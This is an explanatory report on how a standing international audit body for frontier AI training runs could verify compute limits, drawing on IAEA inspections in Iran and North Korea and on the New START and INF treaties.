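# Keeping standing audit bodies for frontier AI training runs working over the long term

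## What is a standing audit body for AI training runs, and does one exist?

A standing audit body for AI training runs is a permanent organisation with its own staff that checks whether developers of large AI models follow agreed rules when they build them. It works continuously or repeatedly, unlike a commission that investigates one incident and then dissolves. No international body of this kind exists. Researchers have published detailed designs since 2025, based mostly on arms control bodies, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

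Such a body would have to last as long as the agreement it monitors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt the most advanced AI development, potentially for decades. They concede that the political will for this is missing. If governments did adopt the agreement, and inspectors lost their access after six years of good work, the agreement would still stand, but nobody could tell whether the parties were keeping it.

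### Training runs and how to measure them

A training run is a computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A large model has billions of them. To train a language model, a program feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the prediction better. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples and reinforcement learning, also count as training runs. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed.

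All this nudging is arithmetic, and the usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter for each token of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go into the guess and four into working out the correction:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP. Training a model a tenth of that size on a tenth of the text takes a hundredth as much, or 10^22 FLOP.

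A developer can work out the count before the run begins, when the run can still be prevented, whereas tests of what a model can do come later. The count also ties the rule to hardware that inspectors can count, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But it is only a proxy for danger. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would ideally tie permission to an approved argument that the system is safe, but they use the size of the run because the science of AI safety is too immature to support such arguments.

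A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets two. Anyone may train a model below 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval from the coalition's authorities, who then monitor the run. The agreement forbids training above 10^24, so it would have banned both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous. The parties could revise them later, as better algorithms make models more capable for the same number of operations.

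The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Chips seldom reach their rated speed in training. At half that speed, sixteen H100s would need two weeks to perform 10^22 operations and four years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 5,000 H100s would pass 10^24 in under five days. An inspector who came once a year could easily miss an entire forbidden run, which is the clearest argument for a standing body.

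### What an auditor could check

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreement. For AI, it starts with the chips. In the simplest version that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors visit a data centre, check the number of chips against the owner's declaration and install cameras to detect any removals. This requires permission to enter but no new technology. Alternatively, a chip can help verify its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay in each answer shows the maximum distance it could be from that server. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. With either method, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are learning to spread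 one training run over many sites, so that no single building need look suspicious.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to check what the chips are being used for. One way is compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors re-run a sample of the logged jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The chip hours left unexplained must be too few for a forbidden training run.

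How complete the operator's records must be depends heavily on the threshold. Over a 30-day month, 5,000 H100s provide 3.6 million chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP at half the chips' peak speed uses about 560,000 chip-hours, so the operator must account for at least 84 per cent of the month's total before an inspector can rule out such a run. An inspector can rule out an unapproved run of 10^22 FLOP only if the unexplained remainder is below 5,600 chip-hours, less than a fifth of one per cent of the total. In both cases, the operator would have to account for even more if a cheat could spread the work over several months or sites. The duty to declare medium-sized runs is therefore much harder to police than the ban on big ones.

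Other methods avoid reading the operator's logs. Inspectors could infer the type of work from power consumption, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state determined to cheat. They consider limits on bandwidth more promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data freely with one another, but their connection to the outside would be fast enough only to send answers to users, and far too slow for the corrections that chips must exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up and monitor it, but they would never have to see the operator's code. A tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip could also take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

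An auditor could also examine the finished model. The hard part is confirming that the tested model is the one the developer actually uses, and running the test without exposing either side's secrets.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to cover. The inspectors they propose would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the agreement permits, where an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that someone had continued forbidden research.

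In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of these methods needed years of research and development before they could be used. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) still describes the mechanisms as uneven in maturity and in need of further testing. For now, an auditor would have to rely on people with a right to enter the building, which is the substitute Scher and Thiergart offer for the missing technology. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also rely on a right of entry, which is a good reason to study what has happened to them.

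### Who sends the inspectors

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used it in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* to compare 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found three ways of supplying inspectors.

In party-on-party inspection, the parties send their own inspectors to each other's sites. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States kept thirty inspectors at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years to check what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A treaty can also create a new organisation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the OPCW, which has about 100 inspectors. Or it can assign the work to an existing one, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did when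 it gave the IAEA, founded in 1957, the job of checking that states without nuclear weapons did not build them. The IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

Multilateral treaties rely on institutions for inspection much more often than bilateral treaties do. In bilateral treaties, 95 per cent of the mechanisms rely on the parties inspecting each other and 4.9 per cent on a new or existing institution. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share is 47.4 per cent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the gap to two things. Two states can manage visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and other governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. They conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate.

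These percentages are based on small numbers. If the comparison includes all 99 mechanisms, the only split that produces both institutional shares is 61 bilateral mechanisms, 3 of them with an institution, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 of them with an institution. Slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms have no institution. The database figures also show only how often negotiators chose each model. Only the histories of particular bodies can show whether the inspections worked, and for how long.

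Andersson Sundén and colleagues also find that inspectors who work for an institution use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from treaty parties that check each other. They infer that an AI inspectorate should rely first on continuous monitoring of computing power and keep site visits in reserve. Given the state of the technology, inspectors would probably have to rely first on site visits in the early years. Scher and colleagues likewise assume that inspectors begin with ongoing physical access to the chips.

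National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote methods of checking on another state. All ten clauses in the database that protect these methods from interference, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from bilateral treaties. An agreement that starts between the United States and China would therefore have plenty of precedent for each side monitoring the other, but very little for a neutral secretariat. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a central technical body, but it also gives special support to independent checking by the two governments.

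### Four conditions for a working body

Whoever employs the inspectors, their work has value only while four conditions hold.

The body needs a valid mandate, meaning the legal authority that sets what it may inspect and until when. The wording matters for AI because a mandate that covered only the first, largest phase of training would let a developer move operations into reinforcement learning, which inspectors would have no authority to examine.

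A standing audit body needs access to the chips, logs, sites and staff that its mandate covers. A formal right of access is not enough if a host can delay a visa or keep one hall of a data centre locked.

A standing audit body needs staff who understand the systems they audit well enough to notice a false declaration, but the AI industry pays several times what an international civil servant earns.

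A standing audit body also needs members who act on its findings, because it has no power of enforcement and governments decide how to respond to its reports. Governments may also fail to request inspections. Most arms control treaties that provide for challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected site) rely on another party to request one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that parties tend not to do so when the suspected state is backed by a great power. They propose that unusual patterns in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

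Losing any one of these makes the other three useless, and the loss can be sudden or gradual. Suspension is a formal or declared halt to inspections while the body or the agreement still exists. For example, in February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its part in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Decay is a gradual loss of access, competence, independence or influence without any formal halt. For example, inspectors might still arrive on schedule after their tools have fallen behind a new generation of chips, the best engineers have left for industry, and the council that receives their reports has stopped discussing them.

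Other governments can respond to a suspension because it is public at once, whereas decay may continue for years before anyone outside notices. Decay is in one respect more dangerous, because governments keep relying on the body's assurances after those assurances have lost most of their value.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The closest things to an auditor today are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government institutes that test advanced models companies submit voluntarily. A standing audit body would instead examine the training runs that produce them. Some American states have begun to write audits of developers into law, but they have no authority over data centres in other countries.

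The UN Security Council discussed the subject on 23 September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI told the meeting that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards for testing models, stronger verification systems, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons. France called for an international framework to regulate the technology. Britain argued that protecting the public could not be left to companies, and China wanted stronger regulation and emergency mechanisms. The United States opposed a global regulatory body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted governments to build their own expertise and limit international cooperation to sharing best practices. An international body could still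 exist without American consent, but it would have no right to enter the American companies it would most need to inspect.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are now in regular contact. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, which China's commerce ministry placed within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. Trump ruled out slowing American development and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, told reporters he was “not looking to open it up” to China.

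An incident channel helps calm a crisis by letting one government tell another that a rogue program was not a deliberate attack, but it gives neither the right to inspect anything. Its scope was unclear before the leaders met again. An investor in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would answer on each side. In the same report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would at least give their experts some practice using a shared technical language.

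Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping it under human control. The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for “super intelligence”, is the Trump administration's name for AI). A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work in practice.

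Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish “joint guardrails” on AI. This was a change of position, as he had long argued that regulation would hand the lead to China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Shenzhen outcome therefore falls short of the first of the four conditions, because there is no text from which an inspector could take a mandate. Trump had also rejected “any form of globalist regulation” in his Shenzhen remarks, which leaves room for a bilateral arrangement but very little for a new international organisation.

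The talks continue all the same, and Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again with preparations under the trade mechanism. A quarrel over tariffs or chips could therefore interrupt the AI talks as well. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

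## What is lost when a country shuts the inspectors out?

Iran is the best-documented case of inspectors losing access, because the IAEA's director general reports on the country to the agency's board every three months. Iran restricted access in stages. It withdrew some of the inspectors' rights in 2021 and removed most of their newer cameras in 2022. Since the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, it has kept them away from nearly all the uranium that worries other governments. At each step the agency lost a different kind of knowledge, some of which it can never recover.

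### How inspectors account for uranium

Nuclear inspection is largely bookkeeping. The operator of a plant declares how much uranium it holds and reports whatever comes in or goes out. Inspectors measure the stock at the beginning and end of a period and work out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of uranium is never exactly zero, because instruments are imprecise and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. If the difference is larger than these causes can explain, either the records are wrong or somebody has taken material away.

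Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a cylinder's seal is intact, an inspector can accept last month's measurement without opening the cylinder. Accounts, seals, cameras and visits together produce an unbroken record, which inspectors call continuity of knowledge. Once that record is interrupted, inspectors can no longer use the old measurement to establish what the cylinder holds today.

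How often inspectors must check nuclear material depends on how quickly someone could turn it into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent of the fissile isotope U-235, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It counts 25 kg of U-235 as enough for one bomb. On 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which needs little more work to reach the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. It contained about 265 kg of U-235, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment.

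Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from what it knew of the plants' past operation. Even with regular access, part of the total was an estimate, but it concerned plants that inspectors had visited within the previous few weeks.

### Fewer rights, then fewer cameras

In the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a deal with six powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal gave inspectors rights beyond those in Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which dates from 1974. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to drop its commitments.

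The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) lists the verification measures that Iran stopped on 23 February 2021. Inspectors lost early notice of new plants, the right to monitor uranium ore and the manufacture of centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), and the wider access to sites and information that an agreement called the Additional Protocol had given them. Twelve days earlier Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, had warned Iran that the agency might never recover the knowledge it would need to resume this work.

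Grossi flew to Tehran and obtained a compromise. Equipment would go on recording for three months, but Iran would keep the data. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, Iran's atomic energy organisation said it would hand over the data if it got sanctions relief and erase them if it did not. The two sides extended the arrangement several times. In September 2021 Iran let inspectors put new memory cards into the cameras but still withheld the recordings (Karimi and Gambrell, 2021, *Iran to allow new memory cards in UN's nuclear site cameras*).

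By then, the monitoring record already had a gap at a workshop for centrifuge parts in Karaj, where an incident had damaged four cameras. When Iran let inspectors see the remains, the data storage from one camera was missing, and the inspectors could not tell whether the recordings from the other three were recoverable, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*.

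In June 2022 the agency's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at sites it had never declared. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras, including some at the Natanz enrichment plant (Gambrell, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*, 2022). About forty others stayed in place. Grossi said the two sides had three to four weeks to restore some of the monitoring before the agency would lose the ability to piece together Iran's most important activities (BusinessLIVE, *IAEA warns of ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear deal as Iran removes cameras*, 2022).

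They missed that deadline. Three years later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) confirmed that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at the declared enrichment plants, so from 2022 to 2025 they knew fairly well how large Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium was, but not how many centrifuges it had built.

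### The strikes of 2025 and the stalemate since

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, so the inspectors never went. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium.

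The IAEA itself stopped the inspections when the attacks began, for safety and with Iran's agreement, and it had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month. The United States had meanwhile bombed three sites. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met, so inspectors remained shut out of the plants after the bombing stopped. Iran had also written on 13 June that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer, but Iran has not told the agency where the material is.

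Inspectors then returned to some sites. On 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo. Under it, inspectors would give notice and visit undamaged plants as before. Iran would first report on the condition of the bombed plants and the uranium inside them, and the two sides would then agree how to check the report. By 11 November, Iran counted eleven inspections since late August, at the Bushehr nuclear power station and at research facilities in Tehran. None was at a bombed plant, and Iran had not submitted its report. On 20 November, two months after UN sanctions returned and on the day the board passed another resolution, Iran declared the agreement terminated.

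In February 2026 the IAEA saw on satellite images that vehicles were regularly passing the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). It asked to go in, and Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped completely until a visit to Bushehr in June.

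On 17 June, President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final settlement would deal with the enriched uranium, for instance by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum dead three weeks later, according to the text of the agency's November report published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site.

On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The main reason was Iran's older breach, its failure to explain the uranium traces, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The dispute over the bombed sites was a further reason. Russia and China voted against, and since either can veto action by the Council, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports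 Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers a response unlikely.

Since the attacks of February 2026, inspectors have entered only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr nuclear plant, which they visited again in September and October. Its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, so it is one of the sites that give them the least cause for concern. In its report of 13 November, the agency repeated that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to the Associated Press and an Agence France-Presse article in Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This reflects the agency's lack of information and is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

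### Iran's legal case

Iran has neither left the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor renounced its safeguards agreement. It argues that the agreement has no provisions for wartime, as Rauf (2025), a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, explains in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* In a June paper, Iran (2026) added that no standard procedure exists for inspecting bombed plants, so the two sides must agree on one first. Iran's mission in Vienna also points out that the agency suspended its own inspections, and it holds the United States and Israel responsible for the obstacles, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran raps IAEA over safeguards expectations amid aggression*.

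Iran's position hardened in November 2026. It told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of further attack, but promised to resume full inspections once conditions allowed, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story in Daily Excelsior. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, told the board that Iran had a legal right to suspend its safeguards obligations but had not yet used it, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah.

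The IAEA replies that the agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. It accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and offers to adapt its procedures. But the agreement requires a special report "without delay" when an unusual event may have caused a loss of nuclear material, and a bombing is clearly such an event. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States told the board that, by the agency's own account, there is now no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out of the damaged plants.

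Iran's case for keeping inspectors out is strongest at the seven bombed plants that held uranium, where unexploded munitions and toxic uranium compounds may lie in the debris. It is much weaker at the thirteen facilities that the June 2025 strikes left undamaged. Iran also reported four attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April 2026, yet inspectors worked there that June. The damage also doesn't prevent Iran from reporting in writing what it knows. Najafi objects to this on security grounds, saying Iran will not describe its nuclear material in detail to outsiders while the threat of attack remains.

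### Why another visit would not settle the matter

If Iran opened everything tomorrow, inspectors would have a decent starting point. Rauf notes that the agency's records from late May and early June 2025 include a count of the tagged cylinders. The whole stock of 60 per cent uranium would fit into about sixteen cylinders, each roughly a metre long, and the agency believes that more than 200 kg of it is still at one site. If inspectors found all the cylinders with their tags intact and the right contents, the agency could recover much of what it knew about that stock.

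If some containers have burst, nobody can accurately weigh the uranium scattered through the broken concrete. A shortfall of 42 kg, less than a tenth of the stock, would be enough for one bomb, and inspectors might never learn whether the missing uranium was under the rubble or somewhere else in Iran.

Even a perfect match would not rule out secret enrichment during the gap. Iran also had about six tonnes of uranium enriched to at most 5 per cent, and it could have enriched some of that further at a site nobody knew about, using centrifuges that the agency lost track of in 2021. To exclude this, inspectors would have to account for all the uranium and all the centrifuges. They can measure the uranium again, with effort, but they have no reliable earlier count of the centrifuges to compare with a new one.

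North Korea shut inspectors out completely. From 1994, IAEA inspectors stationed at its Yongbyon nuclear complex monitored a freeze on plutonium production. In December 2002 the government cut their seals, disabled their cameras and ordered them to leave, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The seals had covered about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea said later in 2003 that it had extracted the plutonium, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006.

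The inspectors came back in July 2007 under a new deal. They could confirm that the plants had shut down, but not how much plutonium North Korea had made in the four and a half years without them. In 2008 the government gave American officials some 18,000 pages of operating records, then refused the sampling that would have tested their accuracy. It expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and tested a second bomb in May. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges and told them that construction had begun in April 2009, the month it expelled the inspectors.

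Other governments knew of both expulsions within days, but that warning gave them no way to find out what happened next. Iran's case is less final, because Iran remains in the treaty, still admits inspectors to one site and says it wants inspections to resume. But the inspectors' return to North Korea in 2007 suggests that a resumption may achieve little by itself.

### The same gap in a data centre

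Stolen uranium at least leaves a shortfall. Computation leaves nothing missing. Take a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents that shuts out its inspectors for 30 days, and assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed (author's calculation):

100,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second × 0.4 × 2.59 million seconds ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP

This is a hundred times the upper limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The total grows in proportion to the length of the gap:

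| Length of the gap | Possible computation (FLOP) | Equivalent number of 10^24 FLOP runs |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 |
| 1 day | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3 |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100 |
| 518 days | 1.8 × 10^27 | 1,800 |

The last row is the time from the first strikes on Iran to the IAEA's report of November 2026. The first row matters more for the design of an audit body. The agency tries to detect a missing bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but a monthly check would be about a hundred times too slow for this data centre. Raising the ban's compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP would ease the problem, because the operator would then need the whole 30 days for a single forbidden run.

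When the inspectors return, they count 100,000 chips, as before. A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions or one left idle. The operator's logs might help, but even if they accounted for 99 per cent of the month's computation, the remaining 1 per cent would be enough for one training run of 10^24 FLOP.

A trained model is also easier to hide than uranium. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors who recover a cylinder of uranium know that nobody else has it, but if an operator handed over a model and deleted its own copy in front of them, they still could not rule out another copy.

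Electricity meters are the best independent evidence that remains. The chips alone in this example would draw about 70 megawatts at full power. Power company records showing that the halls were shut down for the month would rule out a training run there. If the halls were drawing power, though, the readings would be weak evidence of training, because they are a poor guide to the type of work being done.

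### Limiting the damage

No agreement can physically stop a government from shutting inspectors out, but negotiators can limit what is lost when it does. They have tried most of the available methods with Iran, usually in a weak form.

Remote monitoring that continues after the inspectors leave is the most obvious safeguard. Between February 2021 and June 2022 it produced more than fifteen months of recordings in Iran. But Iran kept the recordings, and the Karaj workshop showed how easily some could disappear. Sending the data abroad as the cameras record it would solve the custody problem. The host could still cut the line, but the cut would itself be a warning, and everything recorded before it would be safe. This would be very useful for uranium, since inspectors would know the stock on the last day. For AI, it would preserve the record of past activity but do little about the next seven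 hours.

Stored data are useful only if somebody eventually releases them. The 2021 compromise tied release to the lifting of sanctions, so the inspectors' evidence became leverage in a negotiation they did not control. That November, Grossi told the board that the arrangement had helped preserve continuity of knowledge, but that every extension made that continuity harder to restore (IAEA, 2021). A better arrangement would deposit encrypted data with a neutral party and fix the release date in advance. An AI developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. That would stop the developer from rewriting the logs later undetected, but it would not prove that they were originally complete.

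A return in stages can work, as the inspections under the Cairo agreement showed, but the order matters a great deal. The agreement began with the undamaged plants and set no date for Iran's report on the bombed ones, requiring it only at the earliest possible time. Iran could get credit for cooperating at research reactors while inspectors still couldn't see its most enriched uranium. Grossi still favours this route, and in October 2026 he told the Security Council that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help. A stronger version would set a date for each step and begin with the evidence that would be lost soonest. In a data centre, that means copying the logs before counting the chips, because operators overwrite logs and the chips can be counted later.

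Reconstructing a baseline means working out again what a country has and how it got it. In a statement from the IAEA (2022), Grossi said that Iran would have to supply complete and accurate records, and that the agency would have to check both those records and the stored camera data. Even then, the agency would struggle to match Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water to the position before February 2021. After a trip to Tehran the following year, he spoke only of beginning to establish a new baseline, in remarks the Crisis Group quotes.

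Reconstructing what a country did while inspectors were absent has worked elsewhere. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then opened the operating records of its enrichment plant, and the IAEA concluded that the uranium it had declared was consistent with what the plant could have produced. South Africa wanted inspectors to believe it, and it let them go wherever they asked. Reconstruction therefore works well only if the government has changed its mind. For AI, it would also depend on engineers, who may remember training runs that the logs omit.

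The last safeguard is a rule that counts lack of access as a breach, so that inspectors need not prove what happened while they were shut out. Iran's safeguards agreement comes close to this. Article 19 allows the board to report a country to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The board made that finding on 12 June 2025 but waited fifteen months before making the referral. The four Western governments explained that the delay was meant to give Iran more chances to cooperate. In that time, the data centre in the example could perform about 1,500 forbidden runs.

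An automatic rule would save that time, but it could also punish a country that missed a visit because someone else had bombed it. A fair version would excuse missed visits while there was real danger, but would never excuse a missing written declaration. For AI, the parties could agree that an operator must switch its chips off whenever monitoring stops, whatever the reason, and that the audit body will count any unexplained chip-hours as forbidden training. This would not help with chips at a secret site. Other governments could check whether the chips at a known site were off, because a data centre of this size gives off tens of megawatts of heat and a satellite with an infrared sensor has a good chance of detecting whether it has cooled down.

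## How do expiry dates and withdrawal clauses limit inspections?

Governments can lawfully end inspections by letting a treaty expire or withdrawing under its exit clause, though Iran has kept inspectors out without leaving any agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, the latest date its text allowed. By then, no inspector had visited a missile base under the treaty for almost six years.

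### The legal routes

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for how treaties begin, change and end. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

Expiry is the simplest way for inspections to end, because nobody has to do anything. The 1991 START treaty, New START's predecessor, ran for fifteen years and expired on 5 December 2009, while negotiators were still working on its replacement. New START didn't take effect until 5 February 2011, so for fourteen months neither the United States nor Russia had a right to inspect the other, although both governments wanted a new treaty.

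Withdrawal requires a decision and usually a period of notice. Under Article XIV of New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), either side could leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing side had to describe the events, but it alone decided whether they were extraordinary.

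Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that may leave must give twelve months' notice. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, add that lawyers disagree about another ground for leaving, Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee.

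A withdrawing state remains bound until its notice runs out, so it must still accept inspections during the notice period. Helfer (2019) points out in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that the state can also change its mind in that time. North Korea gave three months' notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and halted the process a day before the notice ran out. It exploited this when it left in January 2003, arguing that it owed the other parties only the one remaining day of notice. Many of them still do not accept the withdrawal as valid.

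The Vienna Convention allows a party to suspend a treaty if the treaty provides for it, if the other parties consent, or in response to a serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. A party that relies on a breach must normally notify the others and give them three months to object. In practice, no court can force a nuclear power to readmit inspectors during the dispute.

Inspection rights can also have an end date of their own, earlier than that of the treaty.

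### The INF Treaty's eighteen years without inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Its duration was unlimited, but Article XI allowed inspections for only thirteen years, from the treaty's entry into force on 1 June 1988 to the end of May 2001. The first three years were for destroying the missiles and the next ten for checking that neither side replaced them. Besides the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and in Utah, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

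The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile and dated the flight tests to the late 2000s, well after the inspectors had gone. Russia denied it. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister, but American officials stayed away because nobody can tell a missile's range from its canister. The United States gave notice the following month and left the treaty in August 2019. According to a note to *Article XV: Withdrawal and Duration*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it either.

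The end of inspections does not by itself explain the end of the treaty. Inspectors with the 1988 rights might well have missed the new missile, because their short-notice inspections covered declared sites connected with the old missiles, and the United States said Russia had tested the new one at a missile range. But when the United States made that accusation, the two governments had no inspectors in place and no working procedure for examining the missile together.

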